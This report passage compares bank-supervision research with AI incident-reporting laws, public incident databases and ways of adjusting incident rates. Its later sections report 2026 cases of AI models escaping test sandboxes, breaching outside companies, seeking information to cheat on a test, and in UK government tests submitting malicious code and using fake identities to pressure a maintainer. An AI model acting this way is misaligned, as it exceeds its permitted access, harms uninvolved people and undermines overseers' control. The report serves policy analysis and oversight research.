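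None of this shows whether stricter supervision changes the outcome, because examiners are strict with banks that are already in trouble. To find out, the researchers used a rota under which federal and state examiners take turns leading the examinations of some state-chartered banks. Earlier research had found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. When the crisis began, it was close to chance whose turn it was. At the end of 2007, both groups of banks had an average rating of 1.58, and capital was 11.0% of assets at those expecting a federal examiner and 11.1% at those expecting a state examiner.

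One strict examination might not matter much in normal times. In the crisis, however, supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks that they had already identified as weak. A bank that happened to draw a strict examiner early therefore faced closer supervision for years. The researchers used the expected examiner to estimate the effect of this difference in strictness:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of stricter supervision (95% interval) |
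|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points (1.9 to 4.5) |
| Days until closure, failed banks | 962 | −432 (−797 to −67) |
| Insurer's cost as a share of the failed bank's assets | 22% | −9.2 points (−18.8 to +0.4) |
| Loan growth, 2008 to 2013 | 14% | −5.8 points (−9.5 to −2.1) |

Strictly supervised banks recognised more losses and reported less capital. They also paid much less in dividends, so they probably had more real capital than they would have had otherwise. Their lending grew more slowly in every category the researchers examined, and they cut branches and staff. Some of the missing loans may have been renewals that lenient supervisors would have allowed for borrowers who could not repay. But lending to businesses also slowed, even though business loans had defaulted less often in the crisis, which suggests that some sound borrowers lost out too.

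The estimates for speed and cost rest on only 116 failures, and the one for cost narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Most of the banks were small, with typical assets of about $130 million. The design also assumes that the federal and state examiners who took turns at each bank differed only in strictness. They may differ in skill as well, which would matter to a government deciding whether to make its existing examiners tougher.

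### More failures at a lower cost each

If half the banks in this study had strict supervision and half had lenient supervision, an average failure rate of 3.4% and a difference of 3.2 points would mean that 5.0% of the strictly supervised banks failed and 1.8% of the leniently supervised ones. The strictly supervised banks would have failed 2.8 times as often, so an analyst who counted only failures would conclude that strict supervision was disastrous.

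Comparing banks' losses leads to a different conclusion than comparing their failure rates. A bank's loans can lose their value long before anyone closes the bank. Insured depositors have little reason to leave, and the owners of an insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they may take larger risks in the hope of recovering. A supervisor who makes the bank admit its losses can close it before it loses more. That closure counts as a failure, while an insolvent bank under a lenient supervisor counts as a survivor for as long as it stays open.

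The researchers give four possible reasons why failures cost less under strict supervision. Banks had kept more of their earnings, supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and more accurate accounts may have made them easier to sell. Strict supervisors also probably closed some banks in better condition. This last reason is less to the supervisors' credit, because closing a healthier bank lowers the average cost of a failure even if it saves the insurer nothing.

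Whether the insurer saves money depends on what would have happened to the extra banks. For 1,000 banks with $100 million in assets each, the study's estimates and the average cost of 22% imply that a failure costs about $29 million under lenient supervision and about $20 million under strict supervision.

| Per 1,000 banks | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the crisis | 18 | 50 |
| Insurer's cost per failure | $29 million | $20 million |
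| Total cost in the crisis | $522 million | $1,000 million |
| Total cost if the other 32 lenient banks also fail later | $1,450 million | $1,000 million |

If all 32 additional banks would have recovered under lenient supervision, strict supervision nearly doubled the insurer's bill. If all 32 would have failed later, at the cost per failure under lenient supervision, it cut the bill by almost a third. The bill is the same under either approach if about half would have failed later. The study's finding of a lower cost per failure therefore does not establish a lower total cost. The insurer's bill also excludes the value of the lending that strict supervision discouraged.

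Timing explains why Kandrac and Schlusche found that less supervision leads to more failures, while a study of the 2008 crisis found that stricter supervision leads to more of them. In the 1980s, thrifts lost their supervisors while they were still choosing their investments, so they took more risk and, in time, more of them failed. The strict examiners of 2008 arrived after most of the bad loans had been made, when the main question was how soon to admit the losses. A count that starts at the beginning of a crisis will include mostly the closures that supervisors order and miss most of the failures they prevented in earlier years.

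### Why reviewers and critics disagree

In their research review *Bank Supervision*, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) conclude that more intensive supervision reduces banks' risk with little effect on their profits, but they find the evidence on lending mixed. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Granja and Leuz, cited in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied what happened after the government abolished the federal supervisor of thrifts. They found that supervision could increase lending by pushing banks to correct poor management, but that strict supervision during a crisis reduced lending.

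Tarullo reads the research similarly, but sees the failures of 2023 as a sign that supervisors still respond too weakly to serious problems. Supervision could lower average risk even if he is right. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from ordinary thrifts and mid-sized banking companies, while Tarullo is concerned with a few very large banks that have no good comparison group.

The research also gives his complaint some support. Ratings predict failure well one year ahead but poorly four or five years ahead, which suggests that examiners often act late. But the thrifts that stopped adding risk when the visiting supervisors arrived in 1986 show that intervention can work before a bank is insolvent. Supervisors' delay in deciding to act may be a bigger problem than any limit on what they can do.

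Most of the modern studies call for caution because many of their authors work for the Federal Reserve, which is itself a supervisor, and because outsiders cannot obtain the ratings and time records that two of the studies use. This does not make the results wrong, and the study of the 2008 crisis reports a negative effect on lending that a supervisor might have preferred not to find. But few independent researchers can repeat the work.

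### From less supervision to none

These studies reasonably support the claim that closer supervision, within the range governments have tried, reduces the risks banks take. They are much less useful for estimating how many failures it prevents. The ratio of 0.84 for thrifts comes from a model of risk-taking, the ratio of 2.8 in the 2008 crisis reflects decisions to close banks, and Mitchener's 0.73 describes one legal power, so an average of the three would have no clear meaning.

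Most of these studies measure only the marginal effect of supervision, so their results are even harder to extend to a world without supervisors. Hirtle and Kovner give a similar caution about the other direction on Liberty Street Economics, writing that the findings hold at the levels of supervision that existed at the time and that a dramatic increase might begin to reduce growth.

The thrifts that lost their supervisors provide the closest evidence, but they kept their rules and deposit insurance. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, depositors could lose their savings and shareholders could owe more than they had invested, so they did some of the monitoring themselves. A bank with insured deposits and no supervisor would lack both private and official scrutiny. The safety of Indiana's mutually liable banks in the 1830s is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government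 withdrew its examiners today and left the insurance in place.

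## What AI developers must report, and what can be counted today

The bank studies all started from a list of banks and a record of which ones had failed. Nobody has yet published either for AI developers. Some developers must by law report incidents, but mainly very serious ones, and the US state laws keep the reports confidential. Public figures come mostly from journalists, courts and the companies themselves.

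### Who must report, and what

The first US law of this kind was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers therefore have less reason to report, which could make them look safer than they are.

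Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

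A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

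Developers don't have to report most near misses, because only the fourth kind of incident can happen without anyone suffering harm. For example, if someone copies a developer's best model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report it, although the same law's whistleblower section does count a theft that causes only property loss.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident. The main difference for reporting is the deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) lists among the marked departures from California's law. Developers in New York must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has happened, compared with 15 days from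 discovery in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act instead covers systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, regardless of how much computing power went into them. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, includes death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Other parts of the Act also require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that group.

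| | California | New York | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Smallest physical harm that counts | One injury, if theft of weights or loss of control caused it | The same | Serious harm to one person's health |
| Events without realised harm | Only deception of the developer | The same | Not included |
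| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

The same event can therefore be reportable in one place and not in another. If a high-risk system gave bad medical advice that killed one patient, the provider would have to report it in the EU. In California it would have to be reported only if the developer had lost control of the model, and bad advice isn't obviously a loss of control. Adding European and American reports together would mix different kinds of event.

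### Reporting duties and supervision

None of these reporting duties amounts to supervision. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and must review them. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law gives the office no power to ask for more information, inspect a developer or delay a release. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties, but only to enforce fixed rules.

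New York comes closer, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will be able to write rules and add reporting requirements. Large developers will pay its costs. The office will still have no examiners inside companies and no power to stop a release. Illinois has gone further on outside scrutiny. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the US to require third-party safety auditors.

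California took a step in that direction in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one new law creates a framework for independent audits and another creates a register of auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November the governor released recommendations for mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These measures would be much closer to supervision, but they are only proposals.

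No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that companies also decide whether to give outside evaluators access to their models, and that they grant it under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

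The federal government can still act forcefully. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But this power is discretionary and does not include the routine right to information that supervisors have.

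Three major proposals in Congress would combine the two. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by early December 2026, so no AI developer in the United States is under a permanent supervisory regime whose record an analyst could study.

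### What the states will publish

California's Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports lists due dates up to 2038 but no filed reports yet.

The first report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders will therefore be unable to work out any developer's incident rate or compare developers. Officials can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so people inside government might be able to compare firms. New York has similar rules, and its first report is due a year later.

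Analysts could still calculate an industry-wide rate from a pooled total if they knew how many developers it covered, but there is no official count of frontier developers. New York's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. This will be the first official list of firms under such a law, but it will leave out smaller frontier developers.

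Suppose the true number of developers is twelve, the size Thomas expects for a self-regulatory body, and California reports no incidents in a full year. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the incident rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25% per developer per year. The real uncertainty would be greater, because this assumes developers noticed and reported every incident.

Adding the two states' totals would not help, since most incidents reportable in one state will also be reportable in the other. An analyst also could not use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both states missed, because nobody can match anonymised records. Even if the records could be matched, the two lists would not be independent, since the same compliance staff would usually decide whether to report to each state.

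The definitions may also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The governor has also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents. If the legislature adopts one, the annual total will probably rise even if developers have become no more dangerous. An analyst could correct for this by counting only incidents that met the old definition, but the anonymised report may not contain enough detail to do so.

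### Models that broke out of their tests

The events that prompted the governor's request are the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an AI agent in its systems, contained it and told the public. The following week OpenAI announced that the agent was a combination of its own models, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to test their hacking skills. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but KTVU reports that they got onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

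Other companies disclosed similar cases over the next two months. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents, not counting one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a case in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's model hacked three companies, according to the Indian Express headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

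#### What they would count as

Under California's law, probably none of these events was a critical safety incident. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause requires that a model both subvert its developer's controls and deceive the developer. Getting out of an isolated environment subverts those controls, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's case is more open to argument, because its test was designed to elicit hacking and not deception. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell.

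California's governor and OpenAI both want the law to cover such events more clearly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting, and that the governor asked for recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Because the proposal covers conduct that "could" do this, it would include near misses.

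The EU definition would include these events only if they caused serious harm to property or breached rules that protect fundamental rights. The AI Incident Database also includes near misses, so a break-in during a test would qualify.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Google's case could be one incident or three, depending on whether we count faults or victims. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Without a definition of an incident, that figure can't be compared with Anthropic's four. A fair comparison would also need the number of hacking tests each company ran, because a company that tests more often has more chances for something to go wrong. The number of customer tasks would be the wrong denominator, since these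 models weren't working for customers.

#### Whether other firms would have disclosed them

In the OpenAI case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack first. It could have done so whoever had built the models, but its discovery was not enough to identify the developer. OpenAI identified itself as the developer after its own investigation. If it had kept poor records or stayed silent, the event might have entered the databases as an attack by an unknown AI agent, and no company's record would have shown it.

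The later disclosures came within weeks of OpenAI's. If OpenAI's disclosure led the other companies to search their records and find their own cases, the detection rate rose sharply that summer, and some of the apparent surge in incidents is due to those searches. Incidents may also have become more common as models got better at hacking, and we can't tell from public counts how much each contributed.

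SB 53 was written for large companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The law probably didn't require them to disclose these events, but it might have encouraged disclosure indirectly, because it protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The companies may also have been influenced by publicity, customers or fear of lawsuits. To find out how much the law contributed, an analyst would need to know how often similar events happened at developers it doesn't cover, and how many of those came to light. A small developer with no disclosures might have had no break-ins, run no hacking tests, failed to notice anything or kept quiet.

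The lawsuit against OpenAI could change what companies disclose. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whatever the suit's merits, companies may conclude that voluntary disclosure is risky. American plants reported fewer injuries once inspectors began using their records to choose which plants to visit, and AI developers could respond the same way.

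### What the public databases contain

Williams and Scurrell (2026) report in *The Watchtower Imperative* that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of AI statistics, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is growth of about 55% a year. Williams and Scurrell consider the totals severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and partly because the laws set high thresholds for reporting.

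Some of the growth may come from better collection. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database encourages volunteers with a leaderboard of who has submitted the most reports. But journalists may lose interest in kinds of failure that have become routine, which would reduce reports of them.

The number of relevant records also depends on the question. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with all 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database. They kept 480 after limiting the period to 2020–2026 and removing malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases outside their subject. An analyst studying whether supervision prevents misuse would need many of the records they removed.

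The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of those 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the rest. A problem that a company finds and fixes quietly never enters the database, so the 5% doesn't measure the share of all incidents that companies notice. The record consists almost entirely of failures that outsiders could see, and it would miss most of what happens in private tests or at corporate customers.

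In the same study, 87.5% of incidents detected by internal monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. This is weak evidence that good oversight within a firm works, mainly because Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance partly by how the incident was detected. An incident found by internal monitoring was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition. They acknowledge that firms with internal monitoring may also simply be better run. The study includes only incidents, so it can't show whether monitored systems have fewer of them.

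### Incidents relative to use

The number of incidents can rise even as products become safer, if people use them much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring AI agents, makes the most serious attempt to account for this. Its researchers wanted a rate like road deaths per vehicle-mile. They couldn't find data for an absolute rate, so they compared the growth in incidents with the growth in use between 2023 and 2025.

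They built two indices by setting each data series to 1 in 2023, where possible, and averaging. The incident index has four series:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database;
- OpenAI's figures for content notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material;
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, of which 173 were filed in the three years.

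The usage index combines the numbers of Google Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages and tokens (the chunks of text that models process) with business spending on access to models. Spending has double weight to balance the other four measures, which mostly reflect consumer use.

The incident index roughly doubled each year, a rise of about 100%. The usage index rose by about 350% a year, which means that it multiplied by roughly 4.5. By 2025 they had reached 3.77 and 19.26, so

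ratio in 2025 = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents relative to use had therefore fallen by just over 80% in two years.

#### How robust the fall is

The researchers recalculated the ratio after removing each series in turn, and it still fell every time, to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. They then removed every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. They describe the result as holding in 44 of 45 versions across both tests.

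That figure makes the result sound more robust than it is. In 15 of the 45 versions, the researchers changed only the usage index, which grew so fast that the choice of series hardly mattered. The one exception is the only version that removes both news reports and lawsuits, leaving just the companies' own figures. In that version, the incident index jumps to 145.8. The researchers attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable. But the jump also means that the finding depends on sources whose growth may be limited by how much journalists and lawyers can handle.

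Individual pairs of series differ widely:

| Incidents | Use | Period | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index | Full index | 2023–2025 | 19.6% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company. Its ratio fell by 12.5% in a year, while the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some real improvement. News reports and lawsuits may also have captured a shrinking share of what went wrong.

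Use multiplied by 19.26, while recorded incidents multiplied by only 3.77. If the true number of incidents per unit of use had not changed, the detection rate would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 25% to 5%. That is a big drop, but the number of journalists did not multiply by 19, and the researchers suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs growing media attention. Some of the fall in the ratio could well be real, but no one knows how much.

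Another reason to give the precise figures little weight is that they don't fit the description of the index as a simple average. Removing one of four series from a simple average can raise it by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but the published figure without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. Series without data for 2023 must therefore enter the index in some way that the description leaves out.

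#### Caveats and interests

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes actual harm, misuse that companies stopped, and unproven allegations. The usage index mostly reflects consumers, although the report is mainly about agents working for businesses, which have reasons to keep failures quiet. Token counts overstate the growth in use because newer models process many more tokens per answer.

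They also argue that their estimate is cautious because counting harms that companies prevented inflates the incident index. But the index measures growth from a starting value of 1, so including prevented harms raises it only if they grew faster than actual harms.

Most importantly, the ratio does not measure severity. The same report finds that the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. Tasks have also changed, since agents can now work alone for much longer. Incidents per message can therefore fall while expected harm per message rises, just as a fall in ordinary failures is weak evidence about catastrophes.

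The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Co-authors include employees of other insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the report says they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Evidence that AI is becoming more reliable supports the case that insurers can cover it profitably, but insurers also benefit when customers worry about risk, and the report says elsewhere that insurability is getting worse. It is unclear which way the company's interest would bias the analysis, but that interest is a reason to want an independent replication.

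### Which comparisons the data permit

Current data allow a rough comparison of the whole industry with its own past. Publicly visible incidents have grown much more slowly than use, at least up to 2025. An analyst can also track a single company's disclosures over time, such as OpenAI's moderation figures, if the company's detection methods stay the same.

These figures can't be used to rank developers by safety. The most visible companies attract the most reports, each company chooses what to disclose, and there is no common measure of exposure. Three providers also account for more than 80% of deployments, so most other developers' products are used too little to produce many incidents, even if they are less safe.

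No one can yet estimate the effect of the reporting laws either. The incident-to-usage index ends in 2025 and covers the industry as a whole, without separate figures for developers inside and outside the rules. Extending it to 2026 would allow a before-and-after comparison for California, but the summer's break-ins changed what companies looked for and what they disclosed. To remove that change by difference-in-differences, an analyst would need a comparison group of similar developers that the law did not cover.

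New York's list will let an analyst take the large developers named on it in 2027 as a fixed group and record every public incident involving them from then on, including those at developers that later close, merge or leave the state. That would avoid survivor bias, but the analyst would still need a comparison group and a source that detects incidents equally well in both groups.

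## Adjusting a comparison of AI developers, step by step

No regime has yet produced the data for a full comparison of supervised and unsupervised AI developers, so the example below is invented. In it, a supervisory regime has run for a year, and someone has counted incidents and tasks at developers inside and outside it.

### An invented case

Five supervised developers report 30 incidents in 3,000 million agent tasks. Twenty other developers report 10 incidents in 200 million tasks. The rates are 1 and 5 incidents per 100 million tasks, so the rate ratio is 0.20 and the supervised developers look five times as safe.

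Supervision also affects how many incidents are recorded. If 80% of incidents at supervised developers are recorded but 25% of those at other developers are, dividing each count by its detection rate gives 37.5 true incidents in the supervised group and 40 in the other. The ratio falls to 0.06.

Most of these tasks were short and unlikely to cause harm. Suppose every recorded incident happened in a long autonomous task, in which an agent works for hours unchecked. Such tasks make up 5% of the supervised developers' work (150 million) and 30% of the others' (60 million). Counting only long tasks as exposure raises the ratio to 0.375.

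The five developers may also have been safer before the regime began. In the year before, they had 12 recorded incidents in 80 million long tasks, while the other twenty had 6 in 20 million. If the detection rate that year was 25% in both groups, the ratio was already 0.5. Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one, as in difference-in-differences, gives 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75.

| Incidents per 100 million tasks | Supervised | Others | Ratio |
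|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Corrected for detection | 1.25 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Corrected, long tasks only | 25 | 66.7 | 0.375 |
| The same, a year earlier | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Later rate ÷ earlier rate | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The final ratio of 0.75 implies that supervision prevented a quarter of incidents, whereas the raw ratio suggested 80%. The factor for the 95% interval is e^(1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/10 + 1/12 + 1/6)), or about 3.4, so the interval runs from 0.22 to 2.5. Supervision could therefore have prevented more than three quarters of incidents or more than doubled them. Distinguishing a ratio of 0.75 from 1 would require all four counts to be about 18 times larger, for a total of roughly 1,000 incidents instead of 58.

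### When an input is wrong

That interval accounts only for chance and takes the detection rates and task counts as known. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Input | Assumed | If it was really | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at supervised developers | 80% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Detection at other developers | 25% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Detection at the five before the regime | 25% | 50% | 1.50 |
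| Other developers' long tasks | 60 million | 80 million | 1.00 |
| Supervised developers' recorded incidents in long tasks | 30 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Exponent linking incidents to exposure | 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

Small errors in the detection rates can together change the conclusion. If the rates are 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 25%, the ratio is 1.03 and the benefit disappears. An analyst who made every other correction but assumed that detection stayed at 25% everywhere would get a ratio of 2.4 and conclude that supervision had made developers much more dangerous. The case for supervision here therefore depends on showing that detection at the five developers rose from 25% to more than 60%.

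The detection rate before the regime is easy to overlook. If press coverage was already revealing half of the five developers' incidents, those developers were four times as safe as the others before supervision began, and their advantage has since shrunk.

Ten times as many incidents would narrow the interval to between 0.51 and 1.10, but the final ratios in the table would be just as far apart.

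### Models that change between the two periods

The invented case compares two successive years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so the agents in the second year would be doing very different work from those in the first.

Abilities can also appear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to see whether models could break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was already testing in July 2026, failed every time. By the start of December, AISI had found that two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra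 15.4 hours.

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such changes only if they raise the danger by the same proportion in both groups. That is doubtful when the regime selects developers by computing power, because the selected developers are likely to gain new abilities first. If new abilities made long tasks 1.5 times as dangerous at the supervised developers only, the effect of supervision would be 0.75 ÷ 1.5, or 0.5. If the other developers were catching up and long tasks became 1.5 times as dangerous only there, the effect would be 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.13.

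An analyst could instead compare models of equal ability, such as a supervised developer's spring model and a rival's autumn model with similar test scores. However, if the supervisor persuaded a developer to hold back a dangerous ability, matching on ability would hide that benefit. Companies may also have improved their defences between spring and autumn, so the two models would face different conditions.

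### Developers that share a model

Many firms that sell AI agents build them on another company's model. If some of the twenty "other developers" use a model from one of the five supervised developers, supervision makes their products safer too, and the comparison understates the effect of supervision.

Suppose long tasks would cause 40 incidents per 100 million at every firm without supervision, and supervision halves the rate for any model it covers. Fully supervised firms would then have 20 incidents per 100 million. If half of the other firms' tasks also run on supervised models, those firms average 30. The ratio is then 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, although the true effect is 0.5.

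One remedy is to attribute each incident to the company that trained the model and compare only companies that train their own. Some incidents happen because of how a firm set up its agent, such as giving it a password it didn't need, so someone would have to decide which company was responsible. The comparison group would also shrink, perhaps from twenty firms to a handful.

Sharing models also makes incidents less independent, because a single fault can cause incidents at many firms. If each fault in the invented case caused three incidents on average, the 58 incidents would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The interval would widen to between 0.09 and 6.1.

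### Use inside the company and use nobody can count

Counts of customers' tasks leave out what a developer does with its own models. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, and a developer may use its best model for research months before selling it. A supervisor who delays a release could lengthen that period of internal use. Incidents among customers would fall, but some of the danger would only have moved inside the company.

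Internal use therefore needs its own incident count and denominator, and the choice of denominator greatly affects the rate. According to its September assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts from many kinds of internal work and found four incidents in total, or less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because it includes a vast amount of work in which a break-in was much less likely. A comparison between developers would have to use the same kind of transcript for each.

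Open-weight models are even harder to compare, because anyone can download and run them privately, so nobody can count the tasks. Abraham and colleagues faced a similar problem with deepfake software. They counted the "stars" that GitHub users had given to eight popular projects to bookmark them, and halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for people abandoning old tools. This gives a rough idea of whether interest is growing, but it doesn't measure use, since someone who stars a program may never run it or may run it a million times.

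If the record includes incidents from downloaded copies but not the tasks those copies perform, open-weight developers look more dangerous than they are. Comparing two periods removes this error only if the uncounted share of use stays the same. Suppose uncounted use of the twenty developers' models grew from nothing to 60 million long tasks between the two periods. Their true exposure would be twice the recorded figure, and the final ratio would be 1.5 instead of 0.75.

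The analyst could leave out downloaded copies and compare only models that developers run on their own computers. That is a fair comparison of a narrower kind of use, but it would miss any harm from a regime that encouraged developers to publish weights to avoid responsibility for what happened next.

### Tests in place of incidents

Government tests seem to avoid most of these difficulties. An official can give every model the same tasks, repeat them hundreds of times and score the results the same way. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate exposure or wait for rare failures.

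AISI's work is the best available trial of the idea. AISI runs the kind of test that a supervisor might use to judge whether a regime was working. It isn't a supervisor itself, since it gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

In July 2026 AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times, using seven models and two simulated company networks. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer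 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned that this "is a count, not a rate", because AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under the same conditions. The public run counts are 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one (3%). If the runs were independent and the models equally likely to misbehave, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

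The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so misconduct in one run made it more likely in others. In some runs, an error in the task instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without breaking the rules.

AISI also did not notice everything as it happened. General security monitoring raised the alarm when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Unless someone reviews every run, tests also have a detection rate, because some failures may go unnoticed.

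#### What the replays found

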